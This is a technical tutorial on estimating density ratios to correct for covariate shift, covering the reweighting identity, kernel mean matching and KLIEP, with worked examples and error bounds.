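# Estimating density ratios to correct for covariate shift

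## What has to be estimated, and why not from two separate densities

In supervised learning, covariate shift occurs when a model's inputs follow different distributions in training and deployment, but the relation of output to input stays the same. For example, a hospital may fit a diagnostic model on mostly young patients and then run it on mostly old ones. If a patient with a given age and test results has the same chance of disease in both groups, only the mix of inputs has changed. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, list robot control, spam filtering, brain-computer interfaces and econometrics among the fields where this can happen.

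The usual correction weights each training example according to how much more, or less, common its input is in deployment. The weight is the density ratio

w(x) = p_te(x) / p_tr(x),

where p_tr is the probability density of the training inputs and p_te that of the deployment inputs. The subscript "te" comes from "test", the word most papers use for the deployment sample, and many papers call w(x) the "importance". Later work credits both the definition of covariate shift and the weighting to Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. In practice nobody knows w(x), so it has to come from data.

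### The reweighting identity

Let ℓ(x, y) be the loss of some fixed model on an input x with output y, for instance its squared error. The expected loss in deployment is

E_te[ℓ] = ∫∫ ℓ(x, y) p(y|x) p_te(x) dx dy

= ∫∫ w(x) ℓ(x, y) p(y|x) p_tr(x) dx dy = E_tr[w ℓ].

The second line only replaces p_te(x) with w(x) p_tr(x). Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, connect this substitution with importance sampling, a Monte Carlo technique that estimates an average over one distribution using draws from another. With the true ratio, the mean of w(x)ℓ(x, y) over the training examples is therefore an unbiased estimate of a fixed model's loss in deployment, and minimising that mean fits a model to the deployment inputs.

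Suppose every input belongs to group A or group B. The training sample has 80 inputs in A and 20 in B, and the deployment sample has 50 in each. The ratio w(x) is 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 in A and 0.50/0.20 = 2.5 in B. Suppose a classifier errs on 10% of A and 40% of B. Its unweighted error is 16% on the training sample and 25% in deployment. The weighted training error is (80 × 0.625 × 0.10 + 20 × 2.5 × 0.40) / 100, which is also 25%. The 100 weights add up to 100 because the mean of w(x) under p_tr is the integral of p_te, which is 1.

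### What the identity assumes

Both lines of the derivation use the same p(y|x). If the relation between input and output has also changed, the correct weight is a ratio of joint densities, which has the additional factor p_te(y|x)/p_tr(y|x) (Feng and Tian, 2024, *Lecture 3*). This factor cancels only under covariate shift, and weights built from inputs alone omit it. If the classifier's error on group B rose to 60% in deployment because the labels there followed a different rule, the true error would be 35%, but the weighted estimate would still be 25%.

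The identity also requires p_tr(x) to be positive wherever p_te(x) is. If the training population had no members of group B, no weights could make up for their absence, and the weighted error would describe group A alone. Feng and Tian think an infinite ratio has no general remedy. They assume that w(x) has a finite upper bound, which is a stronger condition than positivity.

A standard simulation in this literature shows how far apart the two conditions are. The training inputs come from N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the deployment inputs from N(1,1). Dividing the two densities gives

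w(x) = exp(x − 1/2).

The training density is positive everywhere, so the identity holds, but the ratio grows without limit. It is 0.61 at x = 0, 4.5 at x = 2 and 12.2 at x = 3. About one deployment input in 44 lies above 3, but only one training input in 740 does. A training sample of 100 will usually contain no examples from that region, and any it does contain will have a weight of more than 12. Positivity makes the weighted mean correct on average over many samples, but does not guarantee that it is accurate in any single sample.

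Even where both assumptions hold, weighting is not always necessary. Covariate shift affects the fitted parameters only if the model is misspecified, meaning that the model family does not contain the true function. Feng and Tian give the example of a linear relation with the same coefficients in both populations. Ordinary least squares on the training data recovers the coefficients, so the fitted line predicts well in deployment without weights. Critics of weighting conclude that a sufficiently flexible model makes it unnecessary. Sugiyama and colleagues reply that very flexible models have high variance, so one has to choose a model of moderate complexity, usually by cross-validation (scoring each candidate on training examples held out from its fitting). Under covariate shift, that score is biased unless the held-out examples are weighted. This argument shows that the ratio is needed to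 compare models, but it does not settle whether the training loss of a flexible model should be weighted as well.

### The data available

Estimating w(x) requires n_tr inputs from training and n_te inputs from deployment. It doesn't require outputs, because w(x) depends only on x; outputs are used later, to fit or evaluate the weighted model. This suits the common situation in which labels are expensive and deployment inputs are plentiful. Weighting is unnecessary if there is enough labelled deployment data to train on directly, and the problem generally has no solution without any deployment data.

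Estimating w(x) uses no labels, so even a perfect estimate cannot show whether p(y|x) has changed. Checking the assumption that p(y|x) is unchanged requires at least some labelled examples from deployment.

Feng and Tian bound how much errors in the weights can increase the deployment loss, assuming the loss never exceeds a constant C. Training with an estimate ŵ(x) in place of w(x) adds at most 2C times the average of |ŵ(x) − w(x)| over the training inputs, on top of the ordinary error from having a finite sample. The quantity to keep small is this average, so the estimate can be very wrong elsewhere as long as it is accurate at the training inputs. Feng and Tian note that the bound may be loose.

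### Dividing two density estimates

The obvious way to estimate a ratio of densities is to estimate each density and divide. In the two-group example nothing more is required than counting. For continuous inputs the usual tool is kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every sample point and averages the bumps. The bump is usually the Gaussian kernel,

K_σ(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2σ²)),

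a measure of similarity that equals 1 when two inputs coincide, 0.61 when they lie a distance σ apart and 0.01 at a distance of 3σ. The number σ is the kernel width. From n points x_1, ..., x_n in d dimensions the density estimate is

p̂(x) = [1 / (n (2πσ²)^(d/2))] × Σ_k K_σ(x, x_k).

A small σ gives a spiky estimate, and a large one smooths away real structure. Sugiyama and colleagues choose σ separately for each sample by maximising the likelihood of held-out points, then estimate the ratio as ŵ(x) = p̂_te(x) / p̂_tr(x).

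Dividing one estimate by another magnifies errors in the denominator when the denominator is small. In the two-group example, a training sample of 100 from a population with 20% in group B will contain 20 inputs from B on average, with a standard deviation of 4. With 16 of them the estimated weight for B is 3.13, and with 24 it is 2.08, against a true value of 2.5. Over the same range, the estimated weight for A varies only between 0.60 and 0.66. For continuous inputs, a small error δ in the estimate of p_tr(x) shifts the ratio by roughly w(x)δ / p_tr(x), so the shift is largest where training inputs are rare and the weights are already large. In the Gaussian pair, the training density at x = 3 is 0.0044, and an estimate too low by 0.002 raises the weight there from 12 to 22. At x = 0, an error of the same size changes the weight by half a percent.

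Larger samples reduce such errors quickly in one dimension, but the sample size that kernel density estimation needs for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of input variables. For a density with bounded second derivatives, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)), where n is the sample size and d is the number of variables. The lecture notes *The curse of dimensionality* use this rate to calculate how many points give the same accuracy in d dimensions as 100 points give in one, ignoring differences in the constants. Three dimensions need about six times as many points, and eight dimensions need over six hundred times as many. Extending the formula to 20 dimensions gives about four billion points.

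High dimension also causes a failure that is easy to overlook because the estimated weights look reasonable. The weights are needed at the training inputs, and p̂_tr has a kernel centered on each of them. When these inputs lie many kernel widths apart, each one's own kernel supplies nearly all of the estimated density there, so p̂_tr takes almost the same value at every training input. The weights are then nearly proportional to p̂_te and don't reflect how the training density varies.

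Much of the effort of estimating two densities goes into detail that their ratio does not contain. Two densities can both be rough while their ratio is smooth, and the ratio can depend on far fewer variables than the densities do. In *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009) extend the Gaussian pair to up to 20 dimensions, shifting the mean of only the first coordinate, x_1, from 0 to 1. The ratio is then exp(x_1 − 1/2) in any number of dimensions. Someone who estimates the two densities separately still has to model all 20 dimensions, although 19 of them cancel in the ratio. In those simulations, the error from dividing one density estimate by the other rises sharply with dimension.

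Estimating the two densities separately and dividing can still work in some cases. Feng and Tian note that if p_tr stays well away from zero and both densities are bounded, the error in the ratio is at most a constant times the sum of the two density errors, so the approach is adequate with a few variables and good coverage. It also works when a simple parametric family describes the inputs. For example, if we knew that both samples in the Gaussian pair were normal with variance 1, we would only have to estimate two means.

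A partial repair is to smooth both samples in the same way. Feng and Tian describe an estimator by Kpotufe that draws a ball of radius r around x and divides the share of deployment inputs inside it by the share of training inputs inside it, returning zero if too few training inputs fall there. If the ratio is bounded and changes at most in proportion to distance, the error bound shrinks, up to a logarithmic factor, as n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the size of the smaller sample. In 20 dimensions, halving that bound takes about four million times as much data, though the dimension in the exponent can be smaller if the training inputs fill only a thin part of the space. Avoiding separate density estimates therefore doesn't solve the problem of high dimension by itself, and the gain comes from using a model of w(x) that can take advantage of the ratio being simple.

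### Kernels and the space they generate

The direct methods also use the Gaussian kernel, but in a different role. A density estimate needs bumps with a known total volume, whereas the direct methods need K to be symmetric and positive semidefinite, meaning that for any finite set of inputs, the matrix of kernel values between them has no negative eigenvalue. The Gaussian formula can be used for both because it satisfies both requirements.

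Every positive semidefinite kernel generates a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. Its members are the functions that arise from adding up multiples of bumps K(·, x), together with the limits of such sums. The space has an inner product, and hence lengths and distances, with the property that

⟨h, K(·, x)⟩ = h(x)

for every function h in the space. Taking h = K(·, x′) gives ⟨K(·, x′), K(·, x)⟩ = K(x, x′). Each input x thus has a representative in the space, the bump K(·, x), and the inner product of two representatives is a single kernel value. The space of a Gaussian kernel has infinitely many dimensions, but the distance between two weighted averages of representatives is still a finite sum of kernel values that a computer can evaluate.

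Averaging the representatives over a distribution gives the distribution's mean in the RKHS. If the kernel is universal, this mean identifies the distribution completely. An ordinary mean does not, since N(0,1) and N(0,4) both have mean 0. A kernel is universal if its RKHS contains an arbitrarily close approximation to every continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, as the Gaussian kernel's does. With such a kernel, if a weighted version of the training distribution has the same RKHS mean as the deployment distribution, and the weights average to 1, then the weights are the density ratio.

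### Four direct methods

Direct estimation fits w(x) without estimating either density. *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (Huang, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) does this by matching means in an RKHS, which yields one weight for each training input. The other three methods return a function that a user can evaluate at any input, including those held out for cross-validation. KLIEP and the least-squares methods usually represent that function as a weighted sum of Gaussian kernels, ŵ(x) = Σ_l α_l K_σ(x, c_l), with centres c_l taken from the deployment inputs, and fit the coefficients α_l.

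The entries on output and computation below follow a comparison by Kanamori and colleagues. A quadratic program minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. All the problems listed are convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global.

| Method | What it fits | What it returns | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel mean matching (KMM) | Weights that bring the weighted training mean in the RKHS close to the deployment mean | Weights at the training points only | Quadratic program |
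| Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) | w(x), by maximum likelihood on the deployment inputs | A function | Non-linear convex optimisation |
| Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) and its unconstrained version (uLSIF) | w(x), by squared error over the training inputs | A function | Quadratic program for LSIF; one system of linear equations for uLSIF |
| Domain classifier, here logistic regression | The probability that an input comes from the deployment sample, whose odds give w(x) | A function | Non-linear convex optimisation |

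## Kernel mean matching

Huang and colleagues' kernel mean matching (KMM) weights the training inputs so that their mean in an RKHS is close to that of the deployment inputs. Gretton and colleagues gave a longer account in a 2009 book chapter, *Covariate Shift by Kernel Mean Matching*.

### Why equal means give the density ratio

The mean of a distribution p in an RKHS is the function

μ_p = E_p[K(·, x)],

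and its inner product with any function h in the space is E_p[h(x)], the expected value of h. Two distributions with the same RKHS mean therefore give every function in the space the same expected value. If the kernel is universal, the two distributions then agree on the expected value of every continuous function as well, which is only possible if they are the same distribution.

For this purpose, a kernel only needs to be characteristic, which is a weaker property than being universal. *Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* (2009) defines a kernel as characteristic if no two different probability distributions have the same mean in its feature space. Sriperumbudur and Fukumizu (2010), in *Universality, Characteristic Kernels and RKHS Embedding of Measures*, show that a universal kernel also gives different means to different signed measures, which can assign negative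 mass to some inputs. Every universal kernel is therefore characteristic, and the Gaussian kernel is both.

With the linear kernel K(x, x′) = xx′, the RKHS mean contains only the ordinary mean, which many different weightings can match. In the Gaussian pair, the true ratio is exp(x − 1/2), but a weight of 2.62 on every input above 0.30 and zero on the rest also averages 1 and moves the training mean to 1. Matching with a polynomial kernel of degree two would also match the variance, which rules out this weighting but not every other false one. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, in *Density Ratio Estimation*, describe KMM as matching moments of every order, which rules out all the false solutions.

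Suppose someone knows both distributions exactly. KMM then solves

minimise over w: ‖ E_tr[w(x) K(·, x)] − μ_te ‖

subject to w(x) ≥ 0 and E_tr[w(x)] = 1,

where μ_te is the mean of the deployment distribution. The true ratio brings the distance to zero, because the reweighting identity turns E_tr[w(x) K(·, x)] into μ_te. No other solution does. The two constraints make w(x)p_tr(x) a probability density, and if the distance is zero, this density has the same RKHS mean as p_te. A characteristic kernel then forces w(x)p_tr(x) = p_te(x). Huang and colleagues state the result for universal kernels, on the condition that p_tr is positive wherever p_te is.

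### The quadratic programme

In practice there are only two samples, the training inputs x_1, ..., x_n_tr and the deployment inputs x′_1, ..., x′_n_te. Replacing each expectation with a sample average gives the squared distance

‖ (1/n_tr) Σ_i w_i K(·, x_i) − (1/n_te) Σ_j K(·, x′_j) ‖².

The inner product of two bumps is a single kernel value, so the square expands to

(1/n_tr²) Σ_i Σ_k w_i w_k K(x_i, x_k) − (2/(n_tr n_te)) Σ_i Σ_j w_i K(x_i, x′_j) + constant.

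The constant involves only pairs of deployment inputs and doesn't affect the choice of weights. Let K now also stand for the matrix with entries K(x_i, x_k), and let κ be the vector with entries

κ_i = (n_tr/n_te) Σ_j K(x_i, x′_j).

Multiplying the expression by n_tr²/2 and dropping the constant gives the programme that Huang and colleagues solve:

minimise ½ wᵀKw − κᵀw

subject to 0 ≤ w_i ≤ B for every i, and |(1/n_tr) Σ_i w_i − 1| ≤ ε.

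The entry κ_i is large when many deployment inputs lie near x_i, and a large κ_i pulls w_i upwards. The quadratic term works against this where training inputs are crowded, because two similar inputs that both have large weights add a large product to the sum. If no constraint binds, the solution satisfies Kw = κ, which means that at every training input

(1/n_tr) Σ_k w_k K(x_i, x_k) = (1/n_te) Σ_j K(x_i, x′_j).

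The left side is a smoothed count of weighted training inputs around x_i, and the right side is a smoothed count of deployment inputs around x_i, with the same kernel in both. KMM solves for all the weights together, whereas dividing one smoothed density by the other would treat all the weights near x_i as equal.

Without constraints, the closed-form solution is w = K⁻¹κ, but this solution is fragile. Take two training inputs a tenth of a kernel width apart and far from all others. Their kernel value is 0.995, so the two equations for their weights are almost identical, and a difference of only 0.01 between their entries in κ separates their weights by 2. One of them can easily become negative. The constraints limit this in different ways:

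- The lower limit of zero keeps the weighted sample interpretable as a distribution.
- The upper bound B limits how much any single example can influence the model. In a support vector machine, for instance, the penalty for misclassifying an example is multiplied by its weight. If B is smaller than the largest true ratio, the weights cannot be correct everywhere.
- The tolerance ε keeps the average weight near 1.

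Requiring an average of exactly 1 would be too strict, since even the true weights do not average exactly 1 in a finite sample. Huang and colleagues bound the standard deviation of the true weights' average by B/(2√n_tr) and conclude that ε should be of the order B/√n_tr. In the Gaussian pair, the true weights have a standard deviation of 1.31, so their average over 100 training inputs typically differs from 1 by about 0.13. The discussion of tuning below covers how to set B, ε and the kernel width.

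### The two-group example

Return to the training sample of 80 inputs in group A and 20 in group B, and take a deployment sample with 50 in each. Let the kernel equal 1 for two inputs in the same group and 0 otherwise. (The bound B and group B share a letter only by coincidence.) Every entry of κ is then 50. Write S_A for the sum of the weights in group A and S_B for the sum in group B. Up to a constant, the objective is

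½(S_A − 50)² + ½(S_B − 50)².

If no bound is binding, the weights in each group sum to 50. If inputs in the same group share a weight, the weights are 50/80 = 0.625 and 50/20 = 2.5, which are the true ratios.

With B = 2, the weights of the 20 inputs in group B can sum to at most 40. Exact normalisation (ε = 0) requires a total of 100, so group A's weights must sum to 60, which raises each to 0.75. With ε = 0.1, the total may fall to 90, so group A's weights can return to their optimal sum of 50.

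| Constraints | Weight in A | Weight in B | Squared distance between means | Weighted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound not binding | 0.625 | 2.5 | 0 | 25% |
| B = 2, ε = 0 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.02 | 22% |
| B = 2, ε = 0.1 | 0.625 | 2 | 0.01 | 21% |

The last column is for the classifier that errs on 10% of group A and 40% of group B, and whose true deployment error is 25%. The looser tolerance brings the means closer together but gives a slightly worse error estimate, 21% instead of the 22% under exact normalisation, because the weights add up to 90 while the formula still divides by 100. Dividing by the sum of the weights raises the estimate to 23.3%, which is better than both. Anyone who uses KMM weights to estimate an average, rather than to fit a model, should therefore check whether the weights average 1.

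### What the programme costs

The deployment sample enters only through κ, which takes n_tr × n_te kernel evaluations. The training sample is the bottleneck, since the matrix K has n_tr² entries. At eight bytes each, they take 0.8 gigabytes for 10,000 training inputs and 80 gigabytes for 100,000. The computation per iteration of a general-purpose interior-point solver also grows roughly as n_tr³, so ten times as many training inputs require about a thousand times as much computation per iteration.

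*Some notes concerning a generalized KMM-type optimization method for density ratio estimation* (Alecsa, 2023) surveys several ways to make KMM less computationally demanding. Ensemble KMM splits the deployment sample into parts, runs the programme on each part against the full training sample, and averages the weights in proportion to the sizes of the parts. When no constraint binds, the result equals the ordinary solution, because w = K⁻¹κ is linear in κ. However, the matrix K stays at full size, so this method does not help with a large training sample. Efficient Sampling KMM draws bootstrap samples (random draws with replacement) from the training inputs and combines the resulting weights. A variant, SKMM, also partitions the deployment sample. Solving for a tenth of the training inputs at a time cuts the storage for each run to a hundredth, but each run uses a sparser sample of the training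 distribution.

### How close the means come

Huang and colleagues bound the distance between the two sample means when the weights are the true ratios. If the ratio never exceeds B and the kernel satisfies K(x, x) ≤ R², then with probability at least 1 − δ the distance is at most

(1 + √(2 log(2/δ))) × R × √(B²/n_tr + 1/n_te).

The number of input variables does not appear in this bound. The upper limit on the ratio, B, is squared, so a tenfold larger B requires a hundredfold larger training sample for the same guarantee. For the two-group ratios, with B = 2.5 and R = 1, the bound at 95% confidence is about 1.0 with 100 inputs in each sample and 0.10 with 10,000. Two distributions can be at most √2 ≈ 1.41 apart under such a kernel, so the guarantee for 100 inputs is nearly uninformative. There is no guarantee for the Gaussian pair, because its ratio has no upper limit.

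The optimiser finds the weights that minimise the distance, subject to the constraints. If the true ratios satisfy the constraints, the fitted weights therefore give a distance no larger than the true ratios do. Huang and colleagues point out that this does not show that the fitted weights are close to the true ratios. A small final objective value is also weak evidence that the weights are right.

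### The error of a weighted average

Most users care about a weighted average of outputs or losses, and closeness in the RKHS matters to them only because it affects that average. Yu and Szepesvári (2012) bound the error of this average directly in *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift*. They consider an output y between 0 and 1, which can be the loss of a fixed model, and estimate its deployment mean by (1/n_tr) Σ_i w_i y_i with KMM weights. They assume the ratio is at most B and drop the tolerance constraint to simplify the analysis.

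Let m(x) be the expected output at input x. If m belongs to the RKHS, the difference between its weighted training average and its deployment average is the inner product of m with the difference between the two kernel means, so it is at most ‖m‖ times the distance between those means. In the two-group example, m is the classifier's error rate by group, and its norm is √(0.10² + 0.40²) = 0.41. With B = 2 and exact normalisation, the distance is 0.14, so the weighted estimate of the overall error rate is off by at most 0.058. It is actually off by 0.03.

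Adding the noise in the outputs and the sampling error of both samples, Yu and Szepesvári show that with probability at least 1 − δ the total error is at most

(1 + 2C‖m‖) × √(2 (B²/n_tr + 1/n_te) log(6/δ)),

where C² is an upper bound on K(x, x). The error shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, as it does for an ordinary average. The constants are too large for the formula to serve as an error bar, though. With 10,000 inputs in each sample of the two-group example, it gives 0.15 at 95% confidence, while the actual standard error of the weighted estimate is about 0.006.

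The fast rate depends on m belonging to the RKHS, which Yu and Szepesvári call a nearly impossible assumption. A universal kernel may seem to remove the difficulty, because its space contains functions arbitrarily close to any continuous m. But the closer the approximation, the greater its length in the RKHS may have to be, and the matching error is multiplied by that length. How quickly the length must grow determines the rate:

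- **Polynomial case.** If the best approximation of length at most R has an error of order R^(−θ/2), the error of the weighted average shrinks roughly as n^(−θ/(2(θ+2))). With θ = 2 this is n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four. As θ grows, the rate approaches the fast one.
- **Logarithmic case.** If the approximation error falls only as (log R)^(−s), the error of the weighted average shrinks roughly as (log n)^(−s). With s = 1, halving it means squaring the sample size, for example from a thousand inputs to a million.

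The Gaussian kernel can easily lead to logarithmic rates. Under mild conditions, the polynomial rate requires m to have derivatives of every order, which excludes targets with only a few. A classifier's expected error is often even less smooth, since it usually jumps at the decision boundary, while every function in a Gaussian RKHS is continuous. These rates are upper bounds, and Yu and Szepesvári leave open whether the polynomial rate can be improved. They advise choosing a kernel that suits the target function as well as the inputs.

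Under covariate shift, m is the same in both populations, so one could avoid weights by fitting m on the training data and averaging its predictions over the deployment inputs. Yu and Szepesvári compare KMM with this plug-in method and find that KMM has a better rate in n_tr. With θ = 2, the rate is n_tr^(−1/4) for KMM and n_tr^(−0.15) for the plug-in method. Unlike KMM, the plug-in method also requires knowing θ to set its regularisation. However, the plug-in bound depends less on B and n_te.

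This comparison is between two upper bounds, so a better analysis of the plug-in method can change it. Adil and Błasiok (2025) give one in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* for the case where m belongs to the RKHS. To reach an accuracy of a, KMM needs on the order of (MB/a)² training inputs and (M/a)² deployment inputs, where M bounds the length of m. Adil and Błasiok obtain the same orders for a plug-in estimate that uses a different form of kernel regression. They conclude that existing theory does not explain why KMM often does better in experiments. The guarantees therefore give reason to expect KMM to work when the ratio is bounded and the target is smooth, but they don't establish that it beats regression.

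### Matching means without recovering the ratio

A weighting can match the means and still be wrong at individual inputs. In the two-group example, the objective depends only on the sums S_A and S_B. Giving half of group A a weight of 1.25 and the other half zero leaves S_A at 50 and the distance at zero, although the true ratio is 0.625 for all 80 examples. The weighted average of any function that is constant within each group does not change. The weighted average of noisy outputs becomes less precise, however, because 40 of the examples have zero weight. The effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, falls from 64 to 53.

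With a Gaussian kernel, functions of moderate norm in the RKHS vary little within a fraction of a kernel width, so moving weight between close neighbours changes the objective little. The weights can therefore look erratic from one input to the next even when their local averages are accurate.

Departing from the true ratio can also help. Suppose that by chance the training sample contains 76 inputs from group A and 24 from group B. The true ratios would give group B a total weight of 60, and the estimated error would be 28.8%. KMM matches the actual samples, so it lowers the weight of each input in group B to 50/24 = 2.08 and raises it in group A to 50/76 = 0.66, which gives an estimate of 25%. This may be why, in a simulation by Huang and colleagues with one input variable, a line fitted with KMM weights predicted better than one fitted with the true ratios.

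The trade-off is harder when the populations only partially overlap. *KMM-CP* (2026) applies KMM to conformal prediction, which produces sets of predictions that contain the true output with a chosen probability. In a synthetic experiment where some deployment inputs lay in regions with few training inputs, weights from a classifier reduced the effective sample size. KMM matched the means more closely, and a selective variant designed for partial overlap matched them closely while keeping the effective sample size stable.

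### Weights at new inputs

The quadratic programme solves for n_tr separate weights, with no formula connecting a weight to its input. Que and Belkin, in *Inverse Density as an Inverse Problem*, trace this to the fact that KMM uses the RKHS to measure the distance between the means but does not require the weight function to belong to it. Methods that search for a function inside an RKHS, with a penalty on its norm, can write the solution as a sum of kernels and evaluate it anywhere. In KMM, weighting a new labelled example requires solving the programme again with its input included. For the same reason, the weights cannot be scored on held-out inputs in the usual way.

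The simplest extension replaces the separate weights with a model, w(x) = Σ_l θ_l ψ_l(x), where the ψ_l are fixed non-negative functions such as Gaussian bumps. The objective stays quadratic, now in the coefficients θ_l, and the fitted function applies to any input, but the problem becomes less numerically stable. With one bump centred on each training input and the same kernel used throughout, the weights are w = Kθ and the quadratic term becomes θᵀK³θ. If the condition number of K, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, is a thousand, that of K³ is a billion. A large condition number slows optimisers and amplifies rounding errors. *Condition Number Analysis of Kernel-based Density Ratio Estimation* (Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama, 2009) proves that a kernel version of least-squares fitting has a smaller condition number than this form of KMM.

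Other extensions keep the mean-matching objective and change the model or the samples. Alecsa places the kernels on the deployment inputs and generalises the objective to mixtures of several training and several deployment samples, so the loss is zero when w(x) equals the density ratio of the two mixtures. Alecsa also describes a version that models w(x) with a neural network and minimises the distance between the means on random batches, which avoids building the full matrix K.

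Que and Belkin start from an equation that the true ratio satisfies at every input x:

∫ K(x, u) w(u) p_tr(u) du = ∫ K(x, u) p_te(u) du.

This is a Fredholm equation of the first kind, meaning that the unknown function w appears only inside an integral. We can estimate the left side for any candidate w from the training sample, and the right side from the deployment sample. Solving the equation directly would be unstable because the integral smooths w, so very different candidates can give almost the same left side. Que and Belkin therefore look for w in an RKHS and add a penalty λ‖w‖². They call the resulting family of methods FIRE, for Fredholm Inverse Regularized Estimator.

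One member of the family measures the mismatch between the two sides by the RKHS distance, as KMM does. When it uses the same kernel for the distance and the penalty, its solution is

ŵ(x) = Σ_i v_i K(x, x_i), with v = (K² + n_tr² λ I)⁻¹ κ,

where I is the identity matrix. If K is invertible, the values at the training inputs approach K⁻¹κ as λ shrinks to zero, which is the KMM solution without constraints. Que and Belkin accordingly describe this estimator as a regularised KMM. In the two-group example, a penalty of λ = 0.01 gives weights of 0.615 in group A and 2.0 in group B. The penalty barely changes the small weight and shrinks the large one by a fifth, much as a bound of B = 2 would. Nothing in the formula keeps the weights positive or makes them average 1, however, so the user has to check both.

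Que and Belkin also prove that ŵ approaches the true ratio itself in the version of FIRE that measures the mismatch by squared error over the training inputs. If the densities are bounded, the ratio is smooth enough and the deployment sample is large enough, the average squared error over the training distribution shrinks as n_tr^(−1/(3.5 + d/2)), where d is the number of input variables. This rate gets worse as d grows, unlike the bounds on matching means. Halving the squared error takes 16 times as much training data with one input variable and nearly 12,000 times as much with 20.

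## KLIEP: fitting the ratio by maximum likelihood

Multiplying the training density by the true ratio gives the deployment density, so any candidate ratio ŵ(x) implies a model of it, ŵ(x)p_tr(x). The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) chooses the candidate that makes the observed deployment inputs most probable. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, and a longer paper by Sugiyama and colleagues added convergence proofs.

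### The objective

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a density p to a density q is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over p. It is zero if the densities are equal and positive otherwise. From the deployment density to its model, it is

KL = E_te[log(p_te(x) / (ŵ(x) p_tr(x)))] = E_te[log w(x)] − E_te[log ŵ(x)].

The first term on the right does not depend on ŵ. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the second expectation, which the deployment sample estimates by

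J = (1/n_te) Σ_j log ŵ(x′_j).

Neither density appears in J. The log-likelihood of the deployment inputs under the model is n_te J plus the sum of log p_tr(x′_j). That sum does not depend on ŵ, so maximising J also maximises the likelihood.

On its own, J has no maximum, because doubling ŵ everywhere adds log 2. But ŵ(x)p_tr(x) must integrate to 1, which means that ŵ must average 1 over the training distribution. KLIEP imposes the sample version of this condition,

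(1/n_tr) Σ_i ŵ(x_i) = 1,

and the training inputs enter the problem only here.

Sugiyama and colleagues also considered the reverse divergence, from the model to p_te. This divergence averages over the model, so ŵ appears both inside the logarithm and as a weight outside it, and they saw no simple way to optimise it.

### Kernels centred on deployment inputs

In the kernel model ŵ(x) = Σ_l α_l K_σ(x, c_l), KLIEP requires every coefficient α_l to be non-negative so that no weight is negative. The centres c_l are 100 randomly chosen deployment inputs, or all of them if there are fewer. KLIEP uses deployment inputs because the model needs many kernels where w(x) is large and few where it is close to zero, and w(x) is largest where deployment inputs are common and training inputs are rare. In preliminary experiments, Sugiyama and colleagues found that adding centres at the training inputs didn't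 improve the estimates and took slightly more computation.

Let m_l be the average of K_σ(x_i, c_l) over the training inputs. The constraint on the average weight becomes Σ_l α_l m_l = 1, which is linear in the coefficients. J is concave because each term is the logarithm of a linear function. The problem is therefore convex, and it remains so if the user penalizes the squared coefficients, caps the coefficients or allows the average weight to deviate slightly from 1.

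At the solution, every kernel satisfies

(1/n_te) Σ_j K_σ(x′_j, c_l) / ŵ(x′_j) ≤ m_l,

with equality if α_l is positive. The left side is the rate at which J rises with α_l, and m_l is the rate at which α_l uses up the constraint. A kernel that raises J too little for what it uses gets a coefficient of exactly zero. Neighbouring kernels overlap heavily, so a few of them usually make the others redundant. This is why the solution tends to be sparse, which makes ŵ cheaper to evaluate at new inputs.

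The same condition shows what happens when the training sample doesn't cover part of the deployment population. If we multiply both sides by α_l, the left side becomes the average share of ŵ(x′_j) that the kernel supplies at the deployment inputs, and the right side becomes α_l m_l, the kernel's share of the total training weight. Suppose 10% of the deployment inputs form a cluster far from everything else. Kernels centred in the cluster supply nearly all of ŵ there, so they also account for about 10% of the total training weight, however distant the training inputs are. A Gaussian kernel falls off so steeply that most of this weight usually goes to the nearest training input. In a training sample of 100, that example would get a weight of about 10, even if it looked nothing like the cluster. Very small values of m_l are a sign that this may be happening.

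### The algorithm

The algorithm starts from positive coefficients and repeats four steps until they stop changing:

1. **Gradient step.** Add τ Σ_j K_σ(x′_j, c_l) / ŵ(x′_j) to each α_l, where τ is a small step size. This increases the likelihood but usually breaks the constraint.
2. **Projection.** Add (1 − Σ_k α_k m_k) m_l / Σ_k m_k² to each α_l. This is the shortest move that brings the average training weight back to 1.
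3. **Clipping.** Set any negative coefficient to zero.
4. **Rescaling.** Divide all the coefficients by Σ_k α_k m_k, because clipping may have raised the average weight above 1.

The kernel values and the averages m_l only need to be computed once. Each pass then takes on the order of b × n_te operations, where b is the number of kernels.

The estimated ratio depends strongly on the kernel width σ. Sugiyama and colleagues drew 200 training inputs from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1/2, and 1,000 deployment inputs from one with mean 2 and standard deviation 1/4. A small σ made the estimate fluctuate wildly, and a large σ flattened the peak of the ratio. Because J is an average over deployment inputs, users can choose σ by cross-validation, computing J on held-out deployment inputs. The discussion of tuning covers this procedure.

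### The two-group example

In the two-group example, 80 of the 100 training inputs and 50 of the 100 deployment inputs belong to group A. In place of Gaussian kernels, take one function that equals 1 in group A and 0 in group B, and another that does the reverse. The coefficients are then the weights themselves, w_A and w_B, and KLIEP solves

maximise ½ log w_A + ½ log w_B subject to 0.8 w_A + 0.2 w_B = 1.

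With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, setting the derivatives to zero gives

0.5 / w_A = 0.8 λ and 0.5 / w_B = 0.2 λ,

so w_A = 0.625/λ and w_B = 2.5/λ. Substituting these into the constraint gives 1/λ = 1. The weights are therefore 0.625 and 2.5, the true ratios.

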